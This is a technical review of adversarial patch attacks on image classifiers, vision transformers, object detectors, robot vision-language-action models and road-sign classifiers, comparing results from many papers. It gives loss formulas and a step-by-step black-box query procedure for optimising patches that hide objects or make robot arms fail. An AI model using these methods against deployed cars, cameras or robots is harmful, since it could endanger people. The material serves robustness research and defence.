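The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50 outputs a grid of feature vectors, each computed from one area of the image. The network averages these vectors, and a final linear layer turns the average into class scores. Averaging gives every position the same weight but does not limit how large a vector can be. Suppose the vectors at 45 of 49 positions each contribute 4 more points to "banana" than to "toaster", and the vectors at the four positions around a patch each contribute 50 more points to "toaster" than to "banana". The totals are 180 points in favour of "banana" and 200 in favour of "toaster", so "toaster" gets the higher score.

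Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, found this pattern in ResNet-50. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and 99.9% of the final predictions were wrong. They also applied the final layer to each position separately and found that the patches had created extremely large scores for the wrong class.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, tried to derive how large the values must be. For a grid of $h$ by $w$ positions, they write the score of class $y$ as

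$$z_y=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\big(\tilde f_{i,j}+f^*_{i,j}\big)^{\top}w_y+b_y$$

Here $\tilde f_{i,j}$ is the feature vector that the clean image produces at position $(i,j)$, $f^*_{i,j}$ is the change that the patch causes there, and $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the final layer's weights and bias for that class. Yu and colleagues then assume that the clean vectors point entirely towards the correct class, and that the patch changes them in the best possible direction for the attacker. With a few further simplifications, the attack succeeds only if

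$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_{i,j}\|f^*_{i,j}\|>\sum_{i,j}\|\tilde f_{i,j}\|$$

The total change must therefore be at least 71% of the total length of the clean vectors. If the patch affects only a third of the grid, the change there must average at least about 2.1 times the mean length of a clean vector.

For ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues calculated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean length. They tested this bound with LaVAN's attack, using randomly placed patches covering 5% of the image, and it held for 99.2% of the images. The ratio grew with depth, from 1.05 in an early block to 3.39 in the last. These measurements support the derivation, but it is not a proof, because real networks do not reach the ideal alignment it assumes.

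The formula also suggests how these findings fit with LaVAN's. The derivative of $z_y$ with respect to the feature vector at any position is $w_y/hw$, whatever the size of that vector. A patch can therefore dominate the average without having a larger gradient at this layer. Inception v3, the network in LaVAN's experiments, ends with the same kind of average. This is only a partial explanation, because the gradient at the pixels also depends on all the earlier layers.

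### Receptive fields and distant objects

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the standard 224 by 224 input, so a patch anywhere can in principle affect every position in the feature grid. In practice, a patch mostly affects nearby positions. Yu and colleagues use earlier theoretical work to show that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly as a Gaussian curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers.

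Xiang and colleagues' measurements fit this intermediate account. On ImageNet, the patches raised the share of positions that favoured a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. On ImageNette, a subset with ten classes, the share rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. A patch covering 3% of the image changed many more positions than it covered, but far from all of them. Their case study used only ResNet-50, so it didn't test networks with smaller receptive fields.

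Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) varied the receptive field of the YOLOv2 detector in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. Their attack also tests Brown and colleagues' prediction that a patch would not disturb a detector's other outputs. They put a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top left corner of a 416 by 416 image and optimised the patch to hide one category of object. They used only images in which no object of that category touched the patch, and they ignored false detections at the patch itself.

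A patch computed for each image lowered mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. With a white square in the corner instead, mAP was 76.33, and with random noise it was 76.20, so covering the corner did no harm by itself. Trains and aeroplanes lost about 35 points of AP, while dining tables lost only 5. Universal patches, one for each category, were about as effective on unseen images, reducing mAP from 76.85 to 56.24.

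Saha and colleagues attribute the effect to the detector's use of context. YOLOv2 computes each detection from a wide area around the object, because the surroundings usually help. To test this explanation, they shrank the receptive field by reducing the filters in the later layers to a single position. The universal attack then had no effect, with an mAP of 59.55 on clean images and 59.57 on attacked ones, but the change lowered clean mAP by about 17 points. When they instead trained the detector to rely less on anything outside each object's box, its mAP was 76.09 on clean images and 64.84 under attack.

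Unlike toaster stickers, these patches were optimised to suppress other detections. Brown and colleagues' claim may therefore hold for an ordinary classifier patch shown to a detector, but it was wrong if it meant that no patch could affect objects elsewhere in the image.

### Attention in vision transformers

In a transformer, a patch does not need a wide receptive field built up over many layers. The transformer represents each square of the image, often 16 by 16 pixels, by a vector called a token. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token and combines them as

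$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. The dot product between one token's query and another's key sets how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's output. If the token under the patch has a key that matches every query, the patch can affect every token in the image in a single layer.

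Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made an unusually fair comparison of the two architectures. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size, with the same settings and to similar accuracy. They then attacked both with LaVAN's method, aligning each patch with one of the 196 squares into which the transformer divides an image. A patch covering one square, about 0.5% of the image, fooled ResNet-50 in 30.6% of cases and DeiT-small in 61.5%. Patches covering two squares raised the rates to 59.3% and 95.4%.

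Adversarial patches fooled DeiT-small more often than ResNet-50, but the order reversed for ordinary damage such as noise and blur. When Gu and colleagues damaged 96 squares of each image this way, ResNet-50 made errors on 18.2% of images and DeiT-small on 7.4%. Their explanation is that attention can give little weight to a square with no useful content, but an attacker can design a square that draws weight to itself.

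They also repeated LaVAN's gradient measurements, using a single gradient of the original class's score instead of accumulated repairs. A one-square patch received 0.42% of the total gradient on ResNet-50, slightly less than its share of the image area, and 1.98% on DeiT-small, almost four times its share. The strongest gradient in the image fell inside the patch in 0.17% of cases on ResNet-50 and 8.3% on DeiT-small. LaVAN's finding therefore only partly holds for transformers, where the strongest gradient was still usually outside the patch.

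Two comparisons between architectures point to attention as the cause. Mixer-MLP cuts images into the same squares but has no attention layers, and altering one square fooled it 31.36% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues also made other transformers more robust by evening out their attention weights so that no single square could dominate.

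Part of the difference between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 depends on whether the patch lines up with the squares into which the transformer divides the image. When the patch could fall across several squares, its success on DeiT-small dropped from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still higher than on ResNet-50. Moving a finished patch by one pixel cut its success on DeiT-small to 0.27%, and moving it by exactly one square cut it to about 8%. Later attacks, including the one in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* that fooled a Swin model, avoid this weakness by training the patch for arbitrary positions.

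### Attacks aimed at attention

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that tests with ordinary attacks underestimate how vulnerable transformers are to patches. The output of an attention layer is a product of attention weights and values, so its gradient has one part for each. In the transformers they examined, the part for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax is often nearly flat. Gradient steps therefore mainly alter the values and leave the weights almost fixed.

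The Attention-Fool attack adds a second objective that skips the softmax and directly raises the dot products between the patch's key and the other tokens' queries, across all layers and heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer). A variant raises only the dot product with the query of the class token, an extra token used to produce the network's output. The attack works well when the queries form one cluster and the keys another, because moving one key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for nearly every query.

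Lovisotto and colleagues tested a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows each model's accuracy under their stronger version of the gradient attack, with and without the class-token objective. Inputs measured 224 by 224 pixels, except for the two models marked 384, which used 384 by 384 pixel inputs, so the patch covered only 0.17% of the image.

| Network | No patch | Ordinary objective | With attention objective |
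|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The ordinary objective had already broken most of the transformers, and the attention objective added little on DeiT-B. Small gradients therefore explain only part of the transformers' apparent robustness. Placing the patch in the corner also favours ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues found that patches work best near the centre on convolutional networks, while position hardly matters on DeiT. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a central patch could do more damage to a convolutional network.

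The clearest evidence that attention lets a small patch affect the whole output comes from DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near a corner and ignored detections that mostly overlapped it. With a ResNet-101 front end, an ordinary attack reduced DETR's mAP from 54.41 to 31.76. Another attack targeted only attention in the first transformer layer, with no term for the detector's output, and reduced mAP to 2.05. The test used 100 images, and the same attack left an mAP of 29.52 on the ResNet-50 version.

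Papers that describe transformers as more robust often measure something else, such as how well the ImageNet-Patch patterns transfer. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also finds transformers more vulnerable to its own attack, but reports that the ranking depends on how densely and strongly the attacker perturbs each square. Training matters too, since Gu and colleagues found that normalisation methods alone could substantially change a ResNet's vulnerability.

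### Patches against robot-control models

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. Vision-language-action models extend them to robotics by turning a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bottle in the pot" into robot arm movements. An attack usually counts as successful if the robot fails its task. Robots also fail without any attack, so the failure rate under attack needs to be compared with the rate without one.

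*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports failure rates for OpenVLA, an openly available model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. With white-box access, the optimised patches made it fail every time. With black-box access, the failure rate was 86.0% for simulated patches and 79.3% in the physical-patch setting. An earlier black-box method reached 42.3% and 39.3%, about the same as the harmless patch.

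The researchers also showed a printed patch to the camera of a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stopped. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the failure, although the demonstration covers only one task and gives no success rate.

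*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports the most real-world trials of these studies, 50 for each task and condition. Under attack, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle in a pot and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. The attacker needed partial access to the model and a recording of the first part of the robot's movement. The results compare only normal and attacked runs, so some of the failures may come from an unfamiliar object being in view. In the OpenVLA simulations, a harmless patch raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points, much less than the 60- and 50-point drops in success here.

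The black-box evidence on real robots is more limited. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), the robot failed every attacked run across three tasks, each apparently tried three times, and the position of the patch did not seem to matter. The paper describes these results as qualitative. It also reports a larger gap between simulated and physical attacks, which it attributes partly to the robot, because path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can offset some wrong decisions.

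*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) proposes a reusable patch whose position determines which object the robot will mishandle. Position can therefore be essential for causing a particular failure, even if it can be irrelevant when the attacker would accept any failure.

### Which explanation fits which result

Brown and colleagues' hypothesis holds up if "salient" means contributing a disproportionate share of the evidence. The large feature values in ResNet-50 support it for convolutional classifiers, and the attention-only attack on DETR supports a similar account for a transformer. LaVAN's test counts against the narrower claim that the network's output is most sensitive to small changes at the patch. That claim fails for convolutional classifiers and is only partly true of DeiT.

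A patch in the corner of the image hid some objects from YOLOv2. Competition for a single label does not explain this, because YOLOv2 can report many objects at once. The experiment with smaller filters supports the receptive-field explanation, since the attack stopped working when distant pixels could no longer affect the detection.

The robot experiments show that patches can disrupt a task, but not how. The partially observable attack builds its patch using the model's attention between text and image, which is consistent with the transformer results. A direct test would hold the attention weights at the values they have without the patch, then check whether the robot still fails when the patch is in view.

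## Digital experiments on object detectors

Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to report their sticker as a toaster and still detect everything else in the picture. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, pasted the sticker into a photograph and ran the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, which still recognised all the objects. This supports the prediction about the other objects, although the evidence is an illustration and not a success rate. The toaster prediction probably went untested, because the detectors in their experiments had learned the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a standard collection of annotated photographs, which don't include "toaster".

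*The Unseen Adversaries* more recently reported a similar result on COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes, where patches made for classifiers lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding noise to the image as well lowered mAP to 20.89, but the comparison did not include noise alone, so the patch's share of that fall is unknown.

### Attacking boxes and labels together

Liu and colleagues attribute the sticker's failure to the number of outputs it would have to change. Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 candidate regions, in nine combinations of size and shape at each position, but most contain only background, so that number overstates the difficulty. A simpler explanation is that the sticker's training objective had no term for suppressing other detections.

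Their own patch, DPatch, attacks the position of the boxes and their class labels at the same time. It comes in an untargeted version $P_u$ and a targeted version $P_t$:

$$\hat P_u=\arg\max_P\;\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,\hat y,\hat B)\big]$$

$$\hat P_t=\arg\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,y_t,B_t)\big]$$

The detector's training loss $L$ combines errors in box position with errors in class. The operator $A$ pastes the patch $P$ into image $x$ at a shift $s$. The untargeted version raises the loss for the true classes $\hat y$ and boxes $\hat B$. The targeted version lowers the loss for a false annotation whose only object is a box $B_t$ around the patch, with a class $y_t$ chosen by the attacker. In practice, Liu and colleagues describe training both versions on such a false annotation, with the label 0 in the untargeted case, which does not match their first formula.

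The default patch was a 40×40 pixel square in the top left corner, though several of the targeted results come from 20×20 patches. The table gives mAP on Pascal VOC.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | about 3.4 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues report both untargeted results as 0 in their text, but their table lists 2.90 for Faster R-CNN, and the per-class values for YOLO average 3.4.

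The choice of target class mattered far more than patch size. Against Faster R-CNN, a "cow" patch reduced mAP to 0.38 at 20 by 20 pixels and to 0.29 at sixteen times the area, while "bike" and "boat" patches left mAP at about 25 and 33.5 respectively. Moving the "bike" patch around the image had almost no effect. Patches trained on COCO images were less effective against detectors trained on Pascal VOC, leaving mAP at 28.00 for Faster R-CNN and 24.34 for YOLO.

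Training DPatch requires a detector's gradients, so although Liu and colleagues call it a black-box attack, only the tests on a different detector are black-box, and those are transfer attacks.

### Restricting the patch to real colours

Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that Liu and colleagues never clipped the patch's pixels to the range from 0 to 1. The attacked arrays therefore do not correspond to real images, and nobody could carry out these attacks with a printer. LaVAN's network-domain noise was not restricted to valid pixel values either, but the LaVAN researchers said so and also tested valid images.

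Lee and Kolter also dropped the false annotation. They took the image's true boxes and labels $y$ and pushed the detector's loss $J$ up as far as it would go:

$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the detector, $\alpha$ is the step size and $t$ is a random transformation of the patch $\delta$. They compared the two losses on YOLOv3 at several confidence thresholds, using COCO images of 416 by 416 pixels.

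| Test | Threshold | No patch | DPatch loss | Lee and Kolter's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 |
| Clipped | 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Clipped | 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

Some of the effect lost in the clipped test may be due to its harder conditions rather than to clipping. The unclipped patches were 120 by 120 pixels and stayed in the top left corner. The clipped ones could appear anywhere, measured 80 to 120 pixels a side (4% to 8% of the image), were rotated slightly and varied widely in brightness. Lee and Kolter's summary, that mAP fell from 55.4 to single digits, mixes two thresholds. The mAP fell from 55.4 to 13.8 at one and from 40.9 to 7.2 at the other.

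Their explanation for DPatch's weakness is persuasive. YOLO assigns each annotated box to one cell of a grid. Under DPatch's false annotation, only the patch's cell has a box to match, and that cell dominates the loss. The loss is therefore low once the detector finds the patch with high confidence, even if it still finds everything else. With the true annotation, every cell that contains an object contributes, and the loss rises most when the detector misses every object.

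But false boxes also raise this loss. Lee and Kolter's plots show candidate boxes clustered around the patch. The patch also developed zebra stripes, and "zebra" had the lowest AP of any class, 1.27, in the clipped test at the lowest threshold. This could be because the detector classified the patch as a zebra, in which case some of the fall in mAP comes from false detections rather than hidden objects.

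Finally, they printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam, in natural light, with YOLOv3 running in real time. The detector stopped detecting objects that the patch did not touch, including moving ones as long as the patch stayed still. Objects further from the patch were harder to hide. When the patch was at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it, and even then the most confident detections remained. They show the results in pictures and a video but report no success rate.

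### How a patch hides objects it does not touch

Saha and colleagues still provide the best evidence that a patch can fool a detector through an object's surroundings. Their patch, placed in a corner of the image, stopped working when they shrank YOLOv2's receptive field.

Saha and colleagues' main attack lowered only the class probabilities. A version that lowered objectness instead was slightly weaker. It left mAP at 58.49, compared with 55.42 for the main attack, even though it ran for up to 2,000 optimisation steps per image rather than 250. They also tried universal patches on KITTI, a collection of images filmed from a car. AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

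A patch may also hide objects from a two-stage detector by filling its shortlist of regions and crowding out the real objects. Liu and colleagues counted where the selected regions lay and found them clustered around DPatch, whereas without the patch they spread over the whole image. The count is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that crowding alone hides objects, and they found the same clustering in YOLO, which has no separate shortlist.

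Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, returned to YOLOv3 with a loss that lowers objectness directly. They compared every attacked image with the same image carrying a plain white square, which removes the effect of merely covering things up:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{n_i^{\text{patch}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of objects the detector reports in image $i$. If it reports five with the white square and two with the patch, the image scores 0.6.

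Their patch measured 100 by 100 pixels and covered 5.8% of the image. When trained at a fixed position in the centre, it scored 95% in that position and about 18% after a shift of as little as one pixel. Training at random positions raised the score for a movable patch to 73.5%. DPatch, which had seemed to work at any position, was allowed pixel values that are impossible in a real image.

Printed copies of these patches did not hide any objects from the detector. Pavlitskaya and colleagues then added random changes in colour, brightness, size and angle to the training, and the score was 56.1%. They report this figure with their real-world tests but describe only runs on COCO images, so it may not come from printed patches.

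Distance also limits the effect. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) pasted Lee and Kolter's patch at many positions around a tennis racket. The patch stopped hiding the racket once it was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box.

### Training on several detectors at once

Training a single patch on several surrogate detectors can improve transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The method scales its 300-by-300-pixel patch, AdvAD, to each object and places it at the object's centre, so the patch always covers part of its target, unlike the corner patches.

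The training minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, $\sum_m\alpha_m\mathcal{L}_m$, and adjusts the weights along the way:

$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\alpha_m-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}}{\partial\alpha_m}$$

For a weighted sum, that derivative is $\mathcal{L}_m$, so the rule takes weight away from whichever detector the patch fools least. Zhu and colleagues intended this to stop one difficult model from dominating. The adjustment made little difference, since removing it raised mAP by at most 0.4 points on any detector.

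They trained AdvAD on two of their three detectors, so they could test its transfer to an unseen model only on SSD, another one-stage design. They also trained patches on the other pairs, each of which leaves a different detector unseen. The table lists these results as mAP on COCO.

| Detector | White patch | Patch trained on the other two | Patch trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.75 | 28.15 | 22.91 |
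| Faster R-CNN | 45.61 | 33.87 | 29.40 |
| SSD | 52.07 | 32.08 | 30.65 |

These results are good evidence that the patches transfer between detectors in digital tests. The patches lowered the scores of detectors not used in their training by 12 to 26 points more than a white patch did, and including the detector in training added only another 1 to 5 points to the drop. The advantage over simpler attacks is smaller. AdvPatch, an earlier attack that Zhu and colleagues trained only on a small version of YOLOv5, lowered SSD's score to 37.47 and slightly outperformed AdvAD against YOLOv5 on Pascal VOC. Zhu and colleagues also claim high success rates for printed patches, but they show only photographs and do not report the rates.

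In a paper with a similar title, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, trained on one detector at a time and looked for transfer in the design of the loss. Their TriPatch lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, pulls those boxes away from the true position, and tries to disrupt non-maximum suppression. The last part penalises overlap between confident boxes:

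$$\text{penalty}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\;\Big[c_i\,c_j\,\phi(o_{ij}-\tau)\Big]$$

The mean runs over pairs of the most confident boxes, $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $o_{ij}$ is the overlap of boxes $i$ and $j$, $\tau$ is the overlap at which suppression starts, and $\phi$ is a smooth increasing function. Yan and colleagues expect this term to make the boxes delete one another. As written, it does the reverse, because it shrinks when boxes stop overlapping, and suppression deletes only boxes that overlap. Suppression also could not remove the whole group, since it keeps the most confident box. In their tests the attack was weaker without the term, so the term may help another way, perhaps by lowering the confidences it multiplies.

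They tested the patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, and treated each detector's output on the unaltered image as correct, so every detector scores 100% without a patch. On INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, patches trained on the detector under attack reduced this score to between 0.89% (YOLOv2) and 28.40% (Faster R-CNN). For patches trained on another detector, the results table's labels conflict with the accompanying text about which axis shows the detector under attack. The text's version is more plausible, because the table's labels would mean that a patch trained on YOLOv2 fooled YOLOv4 far better than YOLOv4's own patch did. According to the text's version, YOLOv2 fell to 1.15% or lower under every patch, while Faster R-CNN kept 32% to 44% under patches from other detectors.

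Volunteers also wore a 24 cm print at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, at three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues describe the success rates as high, especially from the front. They count 1.5 metres as far range, although surveillance cameras typically view people from much farther away, and car cameras from farther still.

### Searching with queries

Query attacks work on the target itself, so they need no surrogate. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, built PatchBandit to search for the position, pattern and size of a patch together. It works on one image at a time:

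1. Lay a grid of possible positions over the image. Keep an uncertain estimate of how well each kind of position works, draw a random guess from that estimate, and pick the position that looks best under the guess. This is Thompson sampling, which tries uncertain options more often than settled ones.
2. Query the detector with a batch of randomly altered copies of the patch at that position.
3. Move the pattern towards the alterations that lowered the detector's confidence most. With $M$ alterations $\epsilon_i$ and standardised rewards $\tilde r_i$, the update is $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_i\tilde r_i\epsilon_i$, which imitates a gradient step without a gradient.
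4. If progress stalls, enlarge the patch. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

An attack counts as successful only if the target class's highest score anywhere in the image falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. The target is the class with the highest confidence in the clean image. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.32% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, but only 0.92% for Faster R-CNN.

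Choosing the patch's position carefully contributed little on YOLOv5, where a variant without the position features did slightly better, with a success rate of 78.9%. Adapting the patch's size helped more. Fixed patches succeeded on 71.1% of images at 160 pixels a side and on 48.2% at 80 pixels.

The number of queries the attack needs is less certain. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report a median of 1,079 queries for YOLOv5 in one table and 49 in another, and 177 and 8 for Faster R-CNN. The larger figure is about 22 times the smaller for both detectors, so the smaller figures may count rounds of the search instead of single queries. The discrepancy affects their claim that the attack needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier one, which used about 110,000. With 1,079 queries, the reduction is about a hundredfold. The earlier attack also produced a universal patch, whereas PatchBandit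 has to start again for each image.

Four photographs show the same printed patch on bottles. In two of them, YOLOv5 labelled the bottle as a chair and a TV monitor. In the other two, it still detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but placed the box badly. Neither of these detections would count as a successful attack under the strict digital test.

### Why the results do not form a ranking

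| Attack | Patch | Measure | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Corner, 20 or 40 pixels a side, impossible colours allowed | mAP against human annotations | 75.10 to 0.98, Faster R-CNN |
| Lee and Kolter | Anywhere, 4% to 8% of the image | mAP against human annotations | 55.4 to 13.8, YOLOv3 |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | Anywhere, 5.8% of the image | Share of detections removed, compared with a white square | 73.5%, YOLOv3 |
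| Zhu and colleagues | On every object, scaled to fit | mAP against human annotations | 29.27, Faster R-CNN |
| Yan and colleagues | On every person | mAP against the detector's own clean output | 28.40, Faster R-CNN |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | One per image, median 0.92% of the image | Share of images in which the top class disappears | 89.7%, Faster R-CNN |

The Faster R-CNN scores of 29.27 for AdvAD and 28.40 for TriPatch are not directly comparable, because they come from different photographs and have different baselines. AdvAD's score, on COCO, compares with 45.61 for a white patch, while TriPatch's, on INRIA, compares with 100 for no patch, because Yan and colleagues did not count the mistakes the detector made on clean images. Their comparison also has no plain patch, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from covering part of each person.

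Success rates are also hard to compare, because papers define success differently. Suppose a picture contains one car and four pedestrians, and the detector is most confident about the car. A patch that hides only the car is a complete success by PatchBandit's rule but scores 20% by Pavlitskaya and colleagues' formula. A patch that hides only the four pedestrians fails by PatchBandit's rule but scores 80% by the formula.

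### What pasting leaves out

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares digitally pasted patches with stickers of the same patches. For one patch and camera, 99.42% of the pixels differed, by as much as 221 on a scale of 0 to 255. With no patch, the average confidence was 0.96 for YOLOv3 and 0.98 for Faster R-CNN. With the stickers, it fell only to 0.88 and 0.93, so the detectors still detected the objects.

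Schack and colleagues looked for the source of such gaps by printing Lee and Kolter's patch, filming it in a small indoor scene, and then imitating each condition digitally. Geometric changes had fairly similar effects on the printed and digitally pasted patches. Both still worked when tilted by up to about 40 degrees and lost their effect when rotated more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture, although the digital patch was stronger throughout.

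Lighting was harder to imitate digitally. The digitally pasted patch worked at every brightness tested, but the printed one stopped working when the camera overexposed the scene, and mAP returned to its level without a patch. Under a coloured lamp, mAP was 0.4 in the real scene and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation. Some of that difference may come from the imitation, since the network that chose its settings was trained on only 23 images.

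Digital pasting also removes the difficulty of placing the patch. The software that inserts AdvAD finds each object, centres a flat, sharp patch on it and scales the patch to fit, whereas a real sticker has a fixed size and can go in only a limited number of places. The digital scores also all come from single images, while a working camera gives the detector many chances to find the same object.

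## Filmed trials with printed road signs

Researchers usually chose a stop sign for trials filmed from a moving car. Its shape, colours and lettering are standardised, so an attacker knows in advance which surface to cover and where to put the pattern. It is also flat, so a printed sheet can pass for a real sign. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) remark in *ShapeShifter* that people are less likely to accept a printed dog as real.

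### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced the best-known method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). They chose road signs partly because an attacker may have no access to a car's software but can easily reach the objects it films. RP2 looks for a change $\delta$ to the sign that makes a classifier $f_\theta$ output a chosen class $y^*$:

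$$\arg\min_\delta\;\lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M_x$ confines the change to part of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. NPS is the non-printability score that Sharif and colleagues used for their eyeglass frames. The last term is the classifier's loss for the target class, averaged over the images in $X^V$. The alignment function $T_i$ distorts the pattern to match each image, so if the sign appears rotated, the pattern is rotated too.

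The collection $X^V$ contains photographs of real stop signs at various distances, angles and light levels, and Eykholt and colleagues added synthetic crops and brightness changes. They preferred this to using synthetic changes alone, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), because a simulation may leave out physical effects.

They also used the optimisation to decide where to put the stickers. They first let the pattern cover the whole sign, with an $L_1$ penalty that favours large changes in a few places over small changes everywhere. The changes gathered where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed a mask shaped like graffiti there and computed the pattern again.

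The attack used either a poster or stickers. The poster was a full-size print of an altered stop sign that looked faded, and it covered the real sign completely. The stickers were black and white pieces placed on a real sign, forming either abstract blocks or the words "LOVE" and "HATE". The targets were two small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German collection in which American stop signs replaced the German ones, had 95.7% accuracy.

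In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). They counted a success only if the classifier chose the target speed-limit class for the altered sign and had correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by test, they filmed with a phone from a car that started about 250 feet away on a straight road and travelled at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame.

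| Pattern | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The word stickers failed at five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and worked at every position from 15 to 40 feet. The abstract stickers on GTSRB-CNN failed at three positions, all at an angle and within 15 feet. The test included angles of 45 and 60 degrees only at 5 feet, so the high totals do not cover such wide angles from further away.

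The researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they later used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the target class in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label as a success raised these rates to 90% and 100%.

### The objection that cars use detectors

A car's camera records whole scenes rather than cropped signs. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues had already argued that physical attacks would fail when the camera was in a moving car. They computed perturbations for stop signs, allowing much larger changes than usual to test a strong attack. Then they photographed A4 prints of the signs with and without the perturbations. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those with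 the most effective perturbation. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%.

The second pair of figures is weak evidence against the attack, because the detector missed most of the unaltered prints too. One perturbation, computed for a classifier, even worked better at the greater distance, where YOLO detected only 7% of the prints. Lu and colleagues concluded that each attack works best within some range of distances and fails outside it. If so, a car could still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames. The researchers also fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO labelled one altered print a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest.

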